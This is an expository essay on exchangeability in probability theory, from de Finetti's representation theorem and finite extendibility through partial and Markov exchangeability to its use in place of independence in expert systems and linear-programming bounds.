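In the example with ω_2 = 0.2, exactly one of the two events occurs with probability 2(0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6, which again allows six events and rules out seven. If ω_2 were 0.13, the correlation would be −0.48, just within the limit of −0.5 for three events. But exactly one of the two events would occur with probability 0.74, above the table's maximum of 0.667 for three events. The two tests disagree because the correlation could reach −0.5 only if the count were always 1.5, which is impossible.

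In *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory and indistinguishability*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2023) apply the same idea to rolls of a die. They choose two faces, add the probability that two rolls both show one face to the probability that both show the other, and subtract the probability of the one face followed by the other. For two exchangeable rolls, the result can be as low as −0.5. If the rolls are part of an exchangeable sequence of three, it can't go below about −0.167, and if they are part of an endless one, it can't be negative. They call such a quantity a witness, because a low enough value proves that the rolls can't be extended to a longer exchangeable sequence.

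To extend a set by a single event, we can divide each cell in two. A pattern with k successes is followed by either a failure or a success, so

c_k = d_k + d_(k+1),

where the d's are the cell probabilities for the larger set. The probability that all the events occur is the only free choice, and the others follow by subtraction. With ω_1 = 0.5 and ω_2 = 0.2, the old cells are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. If t is the probability that all three events occur, the new cells for counts 3, 2, 1 and 0 are t, 0.2 − t, 0.1 + t and 0.1 − t. Any t from 0 to 0.1 works. But if we choose t = 0, the next division gives one of the cells a probability of −0.1, so the three events do not extend to four. To reach six events, we must choose t = 0.05, the probability of three white balls from the six-ball urn. We therefore have to choose the probabilities for all the later steps together.

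De Finetti's 1930 paper sets up the problem this way, with one unknown constant for each added event and the requirement that every resulting probability be nonnegative. In 1969 he took a geometric approach, which led to necessary and sufficient conditions for yes-no events, according to *On the extendibility of partially and Markov exchangeable binary sequences* (Di Cecco, 2009). N exchangeable events behave like draws from an N-ball urn of uncertain composition, so n events extend to N exactly when their distribution is a weighted average of N + 1 known distributions, those of n draws from each possible urn. These averages form a region inside the simplex of exchangeable distributions, and the problem is to determine whether a given point lies in it. Luciano Crisma published quantitative studies of extendibility in 1971 and 1982. In 2008 Regazzini and Bassetti returned to the unknown constants,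 wrote the conditions as a system of linear inequalities, and gave a determinant-based test for whether the system has a solution.

### How much of the simplex is infinitely extendible?

For a given n, the region of distributions extendible to N events shrinks as N grows, and in the limit only the mixtures of i.i.d. distributions remain. In *Binomial Mixtures and Finite Exchangeability*, Wood (1992) asks how probable it is that a randomly chosen exchangeable distribution of n events is infinitely extendible, and how probable it is that a randomly chosen distribution on the numbers 0 to n is a mixture of binomial distributions. Wood remarks that, curiously, the answers are the same. They agree because each distribution of the number of events that occur corresponds to exactly one exchangeable distribution, and for i.i.d. events that number is binomially distributed.

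If we choose an exchangeable distribution uniformly from the simplex, the probability that it is infinitely extendible is a ratio of volumes. With two events, we can plot ω_1 against ω_2. The exchangeable distributions fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1/2, 0) and (1, 1), whose area is 1/4. The mixtures fill the part between the parabola ω_2 = ω_1² and the line ω_2 = ω_1, whose area is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The probability is therefore 2/3.

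For N events, a classical formula gives the volume of the region that the first N moments can occupy. It is the product of

((k − 1)!)²/(2k − 1)!

for k from 1 to N. The simplex has volume 1/N! when the coordinates are the count probabilities q_1, …, q_N. Changing to the ω's divides this volume by C(N, 1) × C(N, 2) × … × C(N, N), because ω_h depends only on counts of at least h and contains q_h divided by C(N, h). With three events the two volumes are 1/180 and 1/54, and their ratio is 3/10.

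| Number of events | Infinitely extendible fraction of the simplex |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3/10 |
| 4 | 16/175, about 0.091 |
| 5 | 25/1323, about 0.019 |
| 10 | about 0.00000002 |

The fraction falls to zero as N grows, as Leonetti also notes. The representation may still often be available in practice, because nobody picks an opinion at random from the simplex. Clara, who found all counts equally probable, has an infinitely extendible opinion for every N. At a typical point of the simplex, the probabilities vary irregularly from one count to the next, and few people would have a reason to hold such an opinion about a long series of trials.

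### A few events out of many

Someone who judges 10,000 voters exchangeable need not believe that the supply of voters is endless. If she looks at only 100 of them, a mixture of i.i.d. distributions will still describe her opinion about those 100 closely. Diaconis proved in 1977 that the error for the first few of n exchangeable events goes to zero like 1/n. In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, Diaconis and Freedman made the result precise. For any k up to n, the distribution of the first k events lies within

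4k/n

of a mixture of i.i.d. distributions. The distance here is variation distance, which we get by adding up the absolute differences between the cell probabilities of the two distributions. It runs from 0, when the distributions are the same, to 2, when no outcome is possible under both. Half of it is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any statement about the events. For 100 voters out of 10,000, the bound is 0.04, so no probability is wrong by more than 0.02.

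The proof again compares draws with and without replacement, this time k draws from an urn of n balls, and averages over the possible urns. The previous section bounded the difference between the two methods by the chance of drawing some ball twice. For 100 draws from 10,000 balls, that chance is about 39%, too high for the bound to be of much use. But when the balls have only two colours, the colours drawn usually don't reveal that a ball was repeated, and only the number of white balls drawn matters. This number has the same mean under both methods, and its variance without replacement is (n − k)/(n − 1) times its variance with replacement. Here that factor is 0.99, and if half the balls are white, the variation distance between the two methods is only about 0.005.

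If each ball has its own label, we can see when a ball is drawn twice, and the bound becomes k(k − 1)/n. This version holds for observations with any number of possible values. Diaconis and Freedman give examples to show that neither rate can be improved. In *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) give half of k(k − 1)/n on the same scale from 0 to 2, but the two-ball urn is a counterexample. The nearest mixture to it is two tosses of a fair coin, which give each of the four outcomes probability 1/4. Each of these probabilities differs from the urn's by 1/4, so the distance is 1. With k = n = 2, k(k − 1)/n is also 1, so half of it is too small.

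Gavalakis and colleagues are mainly concerned with a different measure, relative entropy. To find the relative entropy between P and Q, divide P's probability for each outcome by Q's, take the natural logarithm, and average the results using P's probabilities. The variation distance is never more than the square root of twice the relative entropy. For yes-no events, they report that the relative entropy between the first k of n exchangeable events and a mixture is at most

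k(k − 1)/(2(n − 1)(n − k + 1)).

Johnson, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis had obtained this from an inequality that Stam proved for sampling with and without replacement. For ten events out of a thousand, it gives 0.000045. An earlier bound of the same type, 5k² log n/(n − k), gives about 3.5, which is too large to constrain the variation distance. The table converts the newer bound into a variation distance and compares it with the others. The last column gives the approximate distance between drawing with and without replacement when half the balls are white.

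| Events considered | 4k/n | k(k − 1)/n | From relative entropy | Half-white urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |
| 10 of 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.0095 | 0.005 |
| 100 of 1,000 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 0.105 | 0.05 |
| 100 of 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

For small samples, the newer bound is therefore about a quarter of 4k/n, and in these examples about twice the distance for the half-white urn. Gavalakis and colleagues also prove bounds for observations of any kind. One of them limits the relative entropy to k(k − 1)/(2(n − k + 1)), however many values an observation can take. For ten observations out of a thousand, this limit is 0.045.

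The approximation depends on k being a small share of n. Making n larger does not help if the person still considers all n events. Suppose she is certain that exactly 50 of 100 exchangeable events will occur. I.i.d. events produce exactly 50 successes with probability at most 0.08, and a mixture can't exceed that maximum because it averages i.i.d. distributions. The variation distance between her distribution and any mixture is therefore at least 1.84, compared with 1 for the two-ball urn. The gap is much wider when the observations can take many values. Vovk considers N observations that are certain to be the numbers 1 to N in a random order. I.i.d. observations include every number exactly once with probability at most N!/N^N, which is below 0.01 for seven observations and shrinks exponentially as N grows. For yes-no events, the corresponding probability falls only in proportion to 1/√N.

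### Exact mixtures with negative weights

If we allow negative weights, the representation is exact again for every finite set of exchangeable events. The physicist E. T. Jaynes proved this for yes-no events, and Kerns and Székely proved it for observations of any kind. Benavoli and colleagues write that de Finetti already knew of the result. For the two-ball urn, the values θ = 0, 1/2 and 1 can have weights −1/2, 2 and −1/2, which add up to 1. The table shows what each value contributes to the four cells.

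| Cell | θ = 0 | θ = 1/2 | θ = 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| A but not B | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B but not A | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Neither | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Two tosses of a fair coin give each cell probability 1/4. Doubling these probabilities gives the two middle cells the right values but makes each of the other two too large by 1/2, and the negative weights remove that excess.

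The method works for any N because an exchangeable distribution has N + 1 cell probabilities, one for each count. If we choose N + 1 different values of θ, none of the corresponding i.i.d. distributions is a linear combination of the others, so we can reproduce any exchangeable distribution by solving N + 1 linear equations for the weights. We can choose the values of θ so that no weight is negative if and only if the distribution is an ordinary mixture.

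The usual rules of calculation still apply. If the first ball is white, multiplying each weight by the probability of white gives 0, 1 and −1/2, and rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0, 2 and −1. The second ball is then white with probability 2 × 1/2 − 1 × 1 = 0, as it should be. Kerns and Székely use this to defend the common practice of calculating with a prior for θ when the observations belong to a finite set. They show that, under the usual conditions, the revised weights still concentrate on the true value as data accumulate, even if some of the initial weights were negative. They also use signed mixtures to derive Fermi–Dirac statistics, which forbid two particles from occupying the same state, from the statistics of independent particles.

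However, the weights are not the person's beliefs about θ. As a betting price, a weight of 2 would mean paying 2 for a ticket that returns at most 1, and a weight of −1/2 would mean paying someone 1/2 to take a ticket that can't cost its owner anything. She would be certain to lose money on either bet.

Her probabilities also do not determine the weights. In *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors*, Janson, Konstantopoulos and Yuan give two other signed mixtures for the same urn. One has weights −5/8, 9/8, 9/8 and −5/8 at θ = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The other has a density over the whole interval, equal to 10 in the middle third and −7/2 elsewhere. All three mixtures give the same probabilities for the two draws, so neither her bets on the draws nor the results of the draws could be used to choose between them.

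Janson and colleagues also point out that higher moments of a signed mixture depend on the choice of weights and may be negative. If we used the weights −1/2, 2 and −1/2 for a third draw, three white balls in a row would have probability 2 × 1/8 − 1/2 = −1/4. The weights at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 also give −1/4. For four white balls, the two sets of weights give −0.375 and about −0.389. An ordinary distribution for θ gives coherent predictions for any number of further events, but these weights work only for the two draws in the urn.

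## What if the events are only partly alike?

Suppose five men and five women take the same medicine. A doctor may think that the order of the patients within each sex is irrelevant, but suspect that men and women respond differently. In 1938 de Finetti covered such cases by weakening exchangeability to partial exchangeability. He sorted the events into kinds and required a pattern's probability to stay the same only when events of the same kind trade places.

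The doctor's probability for a pattern now depends on two counts, the number of men who recover and the number of women who do. Each count runs from 0 to 5, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of counts. She needs one number for each pair, and the total must be 1, which leaves 35 free parameters. In general, as Di Cecco sets out, kinds with n_1, n_2, …, n_g events leave

(n_1 + 1)(n_2 + 1) … (n_g + 1) − 1

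free parameters. For ten events, the number depends on how she divides them:

| Division of the ten events | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| One kind of ten (full exchangeability) | 10 |
| Nine and one | 19 |
| Five and five | 35 |
| Four, three and three | 79 |
| Five kinds of two | 242 |
| Ten kinds of one (no assumption) | 1,023 |

Partial exchangeability requires that the doctor can reorder the women while the men's results stay fixed, without changing the probability. It isn't enough for the men to be exchangeable among themselves and the women among themselves. Suppose there are two married couples, each spouse recovers exactly when the other does, and each couple's recovery is like an independent toss of a fair coin. The two men are exchangeable, and so are the two women. But the probability that only the first man and the first woman recover is 1/4, while the probability that only the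 first man and the second woman recover is 0.

### How evidence about one kind bears on another

If each kind could continue without end, de Finetti's representation still holds, with one unknown chance for each kind. Diaconis (2022), in *Partial Exchangeability for Contingency Tables*, gives the formula for men and women. A pattern in which S of n men and T of m women recover has probability

∫∫ p^S (1 − p)^(n − S) θ^T (1 − θ)^(m − T) dF(p, θ),

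where p is the men's chance of recovery, θ is the women's, and F is a distribution on the square of possible pairs. Once p and θ are fixed, the men's results carry no information about the women's. Evidence passes between the kinds only because a person's opinions about p and θ may be connected.

De Finetti's other example was a pair of coins. Suppose each coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and both values are equally likely. Three people see the first coin land heads three times and then predict how the second coin, which nobody has tossed, will land.

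| Opinion about the two coins | Heads on the second coin, before | Heads on the second coin, after |
|---|---|---|
| They certainly have the same chance | 0.5 | 0.791 |
| They have the same chance with probability 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.674 |
| Their chances are unrelated | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone in the middle row can't go above 0.68, however often the first coin lands heads, because the coins may differ. Tosses of the second coin soon matter more than tosses of the first. If she is practically certain that the first coin has chance 0.8 and then sees two heads in ten tosses of the second, she gives heads on its next toss a probability of 0.2006. Without any information about the first coin, the probability would be 0.2001. Huttegger describes de Finetti's partial exchangeability as a form of reasoning by analogy and notes that for this reason the analogy's influence does not last long.

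A person who thinks the kinds are almost alike puts most of F's weight near the diagonal p = θ. De Finetti suggested a density proportional to exp(−A(p − θ)²), with a large A. If A is 200, the two chances typically differ by about 0.05. As A grows, the opinion approaches full exchangeability.

When there are many kinds of event, a person may also judge the kinds themselves exchangeable. She may think that schools differ, for instance, but have no idea which are better. For two kinds of five events each, this makes "four of the first kind and one of the second" as probable as the reverse, which cuts the free parameters from 35 to 20. Bernardo describes how partial exchangeability leads to hierarchical models, which combine results from related experiments in this way. In such a model, each school's estimate moves towards the overall average. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*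 (2022) explains that how far it moves depends on how much the schools' underlying effects vary, compared with the uncertainty of the separate estimates.

Schools can differ widely and still be exchangeable, just as the balls in an urn can. The same post cites an objection by the statistician Oscar Kempthorne, who asked in 1972 whether an exchangeable prior for schools was realistic when records showed wide differences between them. His objection succeeds if the records also show which schools do better, because the person then has a reason to treat particular schools differently. She can sort the schools by their records and judge them exchangeable within each group.

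With finitely many events, the representation can fail even if each kind, taken alone, is a mixture of i.i.d. events. Di Cecco gives an example with two events of each kind. The table lists the probabilities of the counts, in sixteenths.

| | None of the second kind | One of the second kind | Both of the second kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the first kind | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| One of the first kind | 1 | 3 | 0 |
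| Both of the first kind | 1 | 0 | 5 |

All four events have probability 1/2. The two events of the first kind occur together with probability 3/8, and the two of the second kind with probability 5/16. Both probabilities are above 1/4, so each pair on its own passes the test for a mixture. But to produce the whole table, the two unknown chances would need a correlation of about 1.24, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The second kind can't be extended to three events. When exactly one event of the first kind occurs, exactly one of the second kind occurs with probability 3/4, but among three exchangeable events, the probability that exactly one of a given two occurs is at most 2/3. Di Cecco finds that the first kind can be extended to at most four events.

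### Any summary will do

Both versions of exchangeability have the same form. A person picks a summary of the outcomes, such as the count or a list of counts by kind, and gives equal probability to all patterns with the same summary. Niepert and Van den Broeck (2014), in *Tractability through Exchangeability*, use this as the general definition of partial exchangeability, following Diaconis and Freedman. The summary T can be any function of the pattern, and the condition is that

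T(x) = T(y) implies P(x) = P(y).

The patterns with a given summary form a class. For finitely many events, the distribution is then a mixture of uniform distributions, one for each class, and the mixture is unique:

P(x) = Σ_t P(T = t) U_t(x),

where U_t gives equal probability to every pattern with summary t and none to the others. The proof is the earlier one for urns, with classes in place of counts.

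The number of free parameters is therefore the number of values the summary can take, minus 1, and the distributions form a simplex with one corner for each class. When the summary is the count, the corners are the familiar urns. If the summary is only whether the count is even or odd, there is one free parameter. For three events, one corner is then the earlier example of two fair tosses and the event that they differ, where the count is always even and the four possible patterns are equally probable.

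We learn little about the world from the theorem alone, because every distribution satisfies the definition if the summary is the whole pattern. A person has to decide which summary contains everything that matters to her probabilities. Diaconis finds this harder to think about in natural examples than a symmetry, which only requires asking whether certain events could trade places. For endless sequences, the summaries for different lengths must also fit together.

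### When each outcome may depend on the last

In the earlier example, the probability of rain is 0.8 after a wet day and 0.3 after a dry one. The probability of a whole sequence then depends only on the first day's weather and the number of transitions of each type, such as dry-to-wet, so a list of counts by kind isn't the right summary. For example, "dry, dry, wet, dry" and "dry, wet, dry, dry" both start dry and contain one dry-to-dry, one dry-to-wet and one wet-to-dry transition. After a dry first day, each has probability 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.042.

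Sequences are Markov exchangeable if those with the same first outcome and the same transition counts are equally probable. To count the classes, take sequences of n days that begin dry. If the weather changes c times, the changes alternate between dry-to-wet and wet-to-dry, so c determines how many there are of each. The remaining n − 1 − c transitions are repeats. Any number of them, from none to all, can be dry-to-dry, which gives n − c possibilities. If the weather never changes, there is only one. Adding these up for c from 1 to n − 1 gives

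1 + n(n − 1)/2

classes, and there are as many for sequences that begin wet. Di Cecco proved this formula and corrected a smaller count in the earlier literature. The total number of free parameters is therefore n(n − 1) + 1. For ten days it is 91, compared with 10 under full exchangeability. For three days it is 7, the same as with no assumption, so the condition first restricts a person's opinion when she considers four days.

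A Markov chain is a process in which the probability of the next outcome depends only on the present one. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, proved that an endless sequence that keeps returning to its starting state is a mixture of Markov chains if and only if it satisfies this condition. For the weather there are two unknown chances, a that a dry day follows a dry one and b that a wet day follows a wet one. Given a dry start, the probability of a sequence is the average of

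a^DD (1 − a)^DW b^WW (1 − b)^WD,

where DD is the number of dry-to-dry transitions, and so on.

The person can now learn a pattern that she couldn't learn under full exchangeability. If she considers all pairs of values of the two chances equally probable, she applies the rule of succession separately after each kind of outcome. In Schwarz's example of twenty alternating tosses, the last toss is tails and each of the nine earlier tails was followed by a head, so she gives heads a probability of 10/11 on the next toss. The ordinary rule of succession gives 1/2.

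The new rule also does better in Gillies's game of red or blue. After 700 blue goes and then 300 red ones, red has followed red 299 times and blue has never followed red. The new rule therefore gives a probability of 1/301 for blue on the next go, much closer to the true value of 0 than the ordinary rule's 0.7. The colours aren't a mixture of Markov chains either, because the chance of a change depends on how far the hidden score is from zero.

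De Finetti had proposed treating the Markov case as events of different kinds, with days after dry days as one kind and days after wet days as another. This agrees with the definition by transition counts for endless sequences that keep returning to each state, but not for finite sequences, because some transitions have to come last. In "dry, dry, wet", the successors of the dry days are a dry day and then a wet one. If these two trade places, the sequence begins "dry, wet" and can't continue, because there is no successor for the wet day.

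The requirement that the sequence keeps returning is also necessary. Consider a machine that works for some days and then breaks for good. No other sequence has the same start and the same transition counts, so any opinion about the day of the breakdown satisfies the definition. For example, a person may be certain that the machine will break on day 100. No mixture of Markov chains can represent that opinion, because in each chain a working machine has the same chance of breaking every day.

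### Relations, weights and imprecise beliefs

Some events concern pairs of things, such as whether a given student answers a given question correctly. A teacher may judge that relabeling the students, or separately the questions, leaves the probabilities unchanged, but not that rearranging individual answers does. With two students and two questions, two correct answers can come from the same student, concern the same question, or share neither. These cases may have different probabilities, so there are seven classes of equally probable outcomes and six free parameters. If the four answers were fully exchangeable, there would be four free parameters.

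David Aldous and Douglas Hoover independently found the representation for infinite arrays of this sort. For yes-no events, it is as if each student and each question received a hidden random number, and the same function of the two numbers always gave the chance of a correct answer. Given these numbers and the function, the answers are independent. The function may be uncertain, as θ is for a coin. A finite array, again, may not extend to an infinite one, and Bassan and Scarsini give necessary conditions for extension in terms of the correlations within rows, within columns and between unrelated entries.

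Weighted exchangeability instead lets events differ by known amounts. *Finite and Infinite Weighted Exchangeable Sequences* (Tang, 2023) defines it for general observations. For yes-no events, each event has a positive weight, and the probability of a pattern is the product of the weights of the events that occur, multiplied by a factor that depends only on how many occur. If three patients have weights 1, 2 and 4 and exactly one recovers, the probabilities that it is the first, second or third are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Once the weights are known, N free parameters remain, as under ordinary exchangeability. Independent events with unequal probabilities also fit this definition, with each event's odds as its weight. For example, heads on a fair coin has weight 1 and a six on a fair die has weight 1/5.

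The endless version is a mixture over one unknown number τ, which replaces θ. Given τ, the events are independent and event i has odds w_i τ. Tang reports that every such endless sequence has this form exactly when the sum, over all events, of the smaller of w_i and 1/w_i is infinite. If the weights shrink too fast, only finitely many events will occur, which is too few to determine τ.

Dordzhiev (2025), in *Finite Version of the q-Analogue of de Finetti's Theorem*, studies a case where the condition fails. Moving a success one place later multiplies the pattern's probability by a fixed q below 1, so the weights are 1, q, q² and so on, and their sum is finite. N events still give a simplex with N + 1 corners. For an endless sequence, however, Alexander Gnedin and Grigori Olshanski showed that a discrete list replaces the interval of possible chances. Under one entry in the list, every trial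 succeeds, and each of the other entries fixes the total number of successes in the whole sequence. With q = 1/2 and a total of one, the success comes on the first trial with probability 1/2, on the second with probability 1/4, and so on. The person is therefore learning about a total rather than a frequency. Dordzhiev proves that the finite version's error shrinks like q^n, much faster than the 1/n of the ordinary theorem.

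All these versions assume that a person has exact probabilities. Gert de Cooman and Erik Quaeghebeur extended exchangeability to a person who can only give a range for each probability, so that a set of probability distributions describes her beliefs. They require her to be indifferent between any bet and the same bet with the events reordered, which means that every distribution in the set is exchangeable. Symmetric ranges don't guarantee this. Suppose she puts both "A but not B" and "B but not A" between 0.1 and 0.3, and her set includes a distribution that gives one of them 0.1 and the other 0.3. She has no reason to favour either, but she hasn't judged them equally probable.

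A set of exchangeable distributions corresponds to a set of count distributions, so the count plays the same role here. The rule (r + α)/(n + α + β) shows how someone who holds such a set can learn. If she fixes α + β at 2 but allows any α between 0 and 2, her first prediction ranges from 0 to 1. After seven successes in ten trials it ranges from 7/12 to 9/12, and after 700 in 1,000 it ranges from about 0.699 to 0.701.

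### Which events belong together?

Anyone who uses partial exchangeability has to choose how to sort the events into kinds, and that choice can reverse a decision. Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, show this with an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every subgroup reverses in the whole group. The table gives the number who recover among forty treated patients and forty controls.

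| | Treatment | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The treatment looks better overall but worse for men and worse for women. This happens because most treated patients are men, who recover more often with or without treatment. Lindley and Novick ask the reader to imagine far more patients in the same proportions, to rule out sampling error as the explanation.

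They ask which patients in the table a new patient is exchangeable with. If recovery depends on both treatment and sex, there are four groups of patients, and a new man who takes the treatment belongs with the thirty treated men. If the doctor doesn't know the patient's sex, she must average over it, using the same proportion of men for both options because choosing a treatment doesn't change anyone's sex. If half are men, the probability of recovery is 0.4 with the treatment and 0.5 without it. The difference is 0.1 whatever the proportion, so she should prefer the control.

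Now suppose the same numbers describe plants. White and black varieties replace treatment and control, a high yield replaces recovery, and tall and short plants replace men and women. Height is a result of the variety, since three quarters of the white plants grew tall and only a quarter of the black ones did. A farmer choosing a seed can't know how tall the plant will be, and a new white plant is exchangeable with all forty white plants in height and yield together. The farmer therefore has only two kinds of plant to compare, white and black, so the 50% and 40% in the bottom row are the right figures and the farmer should plant the white variety. The data are the same in both cases, so no analysis of the table alone could have given both answers.

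Exchangeability may also hold for one event given another but not in the opposite direction. Suppose a test is positive for 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. In a city where 20% of people have the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 67% chance of having it. In a town where only 2% have it, new patients may still be exchangeable with the city's patients in how they respond to the test, given whether they are ill. But they are not exchangeable in whether they are ill, and someone who tests positive there has only about a 14% chance of having the disease. Lindley and Novick warn that statisticians often carry over the wrong conditional probability, which in this example would be the 67%.

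They avoid basing their account on causation because they think it lacks a good enough definition, but they recommend it as a guide to judging exchangeability, along with the order of events. A patient's sex comes before the treatment, whereas a plant's height comes after the choice of variety. A critic can reply that the doctor and the farmer group the same numbers differently because of what they know about causes, which seems right for this example. They can use exchangeability to state exactly what each assumes about the next case, but not to decide which assumption to make.

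Dividing the patients by sex doesn't guarantee the right answer either. Lindley and Novick point out that a further division, such as into rural and urban patients, could reverse the comparison again, so that the treatment is better for every combination of sex and residence. Assigning treatments at random helps, because most people will then agree that the assignment has no connection with sex, residence or any other earlier factor. Without random assignment, the doctor has to judge which differences between patients matter, and one of those may be something nobody recorded.

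## How is exchangeability used in place of independence in reasoning systems?

Expert systems, the reasoning programs of the 1970s and 1980s, applied specialists' rules to tasks such as medical diagnosis. Few of the rules were certain, so designers attached numbers to them, called names like "certainty factor" and "rule strength". In his 1987 note, Ursic complained that the designers confused which quantities a system should compute with how it should compute them. As a result, any vendor could claim that its package computed something quite different from a rival's, and nobody could show otherwise. Ursic wanted designers to state their assumptions as equations about ordinary probabilities and then solve the equations by whatever numerical method worked best.

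### Two ratios for two events

For two events A and B, let x, y, z and w again be the probabilities of "A and B", "A but not B", "B but not A" and "neither". Ursic measures dependence with the ratio

Q = xw/(yz).

This is the odds of A when B occurs, x/z, divided by the odds of A when B fails, y/w. It equals 1 exactly when the events are independent. The letter comes from the statistician Udny Yule, who chose it in honour of Adolphe Quetelet. Ursic adds a second ratio, with an F for de Finetti:

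F = y/z.

F is the odds of A given B, x/z, divided by the odds of B given A, x/y. It equals 1 when y = z. Since P(A) = x + y and P(B) = x + z, this means that A and B are equally probable, but it doesn't restrict how they depend on each other.

In Ursic's example of dependence, a car of brand A has a 0.003 probability of transmission trouble, compared with 0.001 for other cars. If brand A makes a tenth of all cars, Q is 3.006 and F is about 111. F is so large because cars of brand A are much more common than transmission trouble. If brand A made one car in 998, Q would stay the same but F would be exactly 1. "The car is of brand A" and "the car has transmission trouble" would then be exchangeable, even though trouble is three times as frequent in brand A as in other cars.

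With more than two events, F can equal 1 for every pair even though the events are not exchangeable, as with the three rainy days. A system that assumes exchangeability for N events therefore has to equate all the cells that have the same count.

Ursic wrote that many events in approximate reasoning are "more precisely modeled by assuming exchangeability than independence". He pointed out that people usually don't know whether two events are independent, and that exchangeability leaves as many free parameters as independence does. He offered no experiment to support his claim. It is plausible for similar things, such as the components of a machine or the patients in a trial. It is much less plausible for a patient's symptoms, because fever and a stiff neck are not equally probable, and independence, unlike exchangeability, allows them different probabilities.

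### The cost of assuming independence

Suppose an engineer thinks that each of ten components has a probability of 0.5 of failing in the next earthquake. If she treats the failures as independent, all ten fail with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.001. But perhaps she is really unsure how strong the earthquake will be. In a weak one each component fails with probability 0.2, in a strong one with probability 0.8, and she considers the two equally likely. Each component still has a probability of 0.5 of failing, but now all ten fail with probability

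(0.2^10 + 0.8^10)/2 ≈ 0.054,

which is 55 times as high. The backup components are there for exactly this case, so the error matters.

Exchangeability alone doesn't give her the 0.054. As with the lender's borrowers, it doesn't specify how the failures depend on one another, so the probability that all ten fail could be anything from 0 to 0.5. A system that replaces independence with exchangeability must therefore either ask her about the number of failures or report a range.

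### Bounds from linear programming

In 1854, George Boole posed the general problem of finding the probability of an event from the probabilities of other events connected with it. The given probabilities usually don't determine the answer. De Finetti proved that the coherent answers, if there are any, form an interval that includes its endpoints. Mundici also proves this result, which de Finetti called the Fundamental Theorem of Probability.

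For two events, Boole had already found the range of possible probabilities for "A and B". The largest possible value is the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and the smallest is P(A) + P(B) − 1, or 0 if that is negative. In a companion paper, *Generalizing Fuzzy Logic Probabilistic Inferences* (1987), Ursic notes that probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 put "A and B" between 0.2 and 0.4. Fuzzy logic, a rival method of the time, used the upper limit as the answer.

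Applying Boole's rule to each pair separately can miss constraints on three events taken together. Suppose A, B and C each have probability 0.4. The rule allows any pair to have probability 0. But if no two of the events could occur together, the probability that at least one occurs would be 1.2, which is impossible. The probabilities of the three pairs must therefore add up to at least 0.2.

Linear programming finds all such limits by maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to linear equations and inequalities. The unknowns here are the eight cell probabilities, which must be nonnegative and add up to 1. Each piece of information adds an equation. For example, P(A) = 0.4 means that the four cells in which A occurs add up to 0.4. A logical rule such as "A implies B" sets some cells to 0.

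Exchangeability fits into this scheme because it also consists of linear equations, each setting one cell equal to another. Ursic's note gives this as a practical advantage. Independence usually doesn't fit. Any average of solutions to a linear program is also a solution, but an average of independent distributions, like the one for the coin with a chance of 0.2 or 0.8, is usually not independent.

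The table shows what different assumptions imply for the three events of probability 0.4.

| Assumption about A, B and C | "A but not B" | At least two of the three occur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Exchangeable | 0 to 0.333 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Exchangeable and infinitely extendible | 0 to 0.24 | 0.325 to 0.45 |
| Independent | 0.24 | 0.352 |

"A but not B" has probability 0.4 if A and C occur together with probability 0.4, B occurs alone with probability 0.4, and none of the three occurs with probability 0.2. This is not exchangeable, because A always occurs with C and never with B. Under exchangeability, each pair of events has the same probability ω_2 of occurring together. These three probabilities add up to at least 0.2, so ω_2 is at least 0.0667, and "A but not B" has probability at most 0.4 − 0.0667 = 0.333. It reaches this limit when the number of events that occur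 is one with probability 0.8 and two with probability 0.2.

The third row adds the assumption that the events could be the first in an infinite exchangeable sequence. By the representation theorem, ω_2 is then at least 0.4², so "A but not B" has probability at most 0.24, which is its value under independence. Someone who assumes independence when the events tend to occur together will overestimate how often A occurs without B.

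These programs are difficult to solve because of their size. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) describes the standard version, published by Nils Nilsson in 1986, which has one unknown for each of the 2^N cells. Deciding whether the given probabilities are coherent is NP-hard. If all of them are 1, one must decide whether a set of logical formulas can be true together, and no known method always does this in polynomial time. Ursic remarks that one could apply the full procedure to ten events but not to a hundred. He proposed splitting a problem into small programs of five to ten events, which give correct but wider bounds. In his experience, the bounds improved quickly at first, but after that each doubling of precision took at least twice the computing time.

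### When the smaller program gives the same answer

The range in the last column of the table is the same with and without exchangeability. This happens whenever the question and the data are both symmetric, meaning that relabelling the events doesn't change them. "At least two of the three occur" is a symmetric question, and "each event has probability 0.4" is symmetric data.

The proof starts with any joint distribution that fits the data and gives the event in question probability v. Reordering the N events produces a distribution that also fits the data and gives v, because relabelling affects neither the data nor the question. The average of the distributions from all N! orders fits the data, since an average of solutions to linear constraints is also a solution, and it gives v because every distribution in it does. The average is also exchangeable, because another reordering of the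 events only rearranges the distributions in it. So whenever some distribution that fits the data gives the answer v, an exchangeable one does too. Exchangeable distributions that fit the data can't give any additional answers, because they are among the distributions we started with, so the two ranges are the same.

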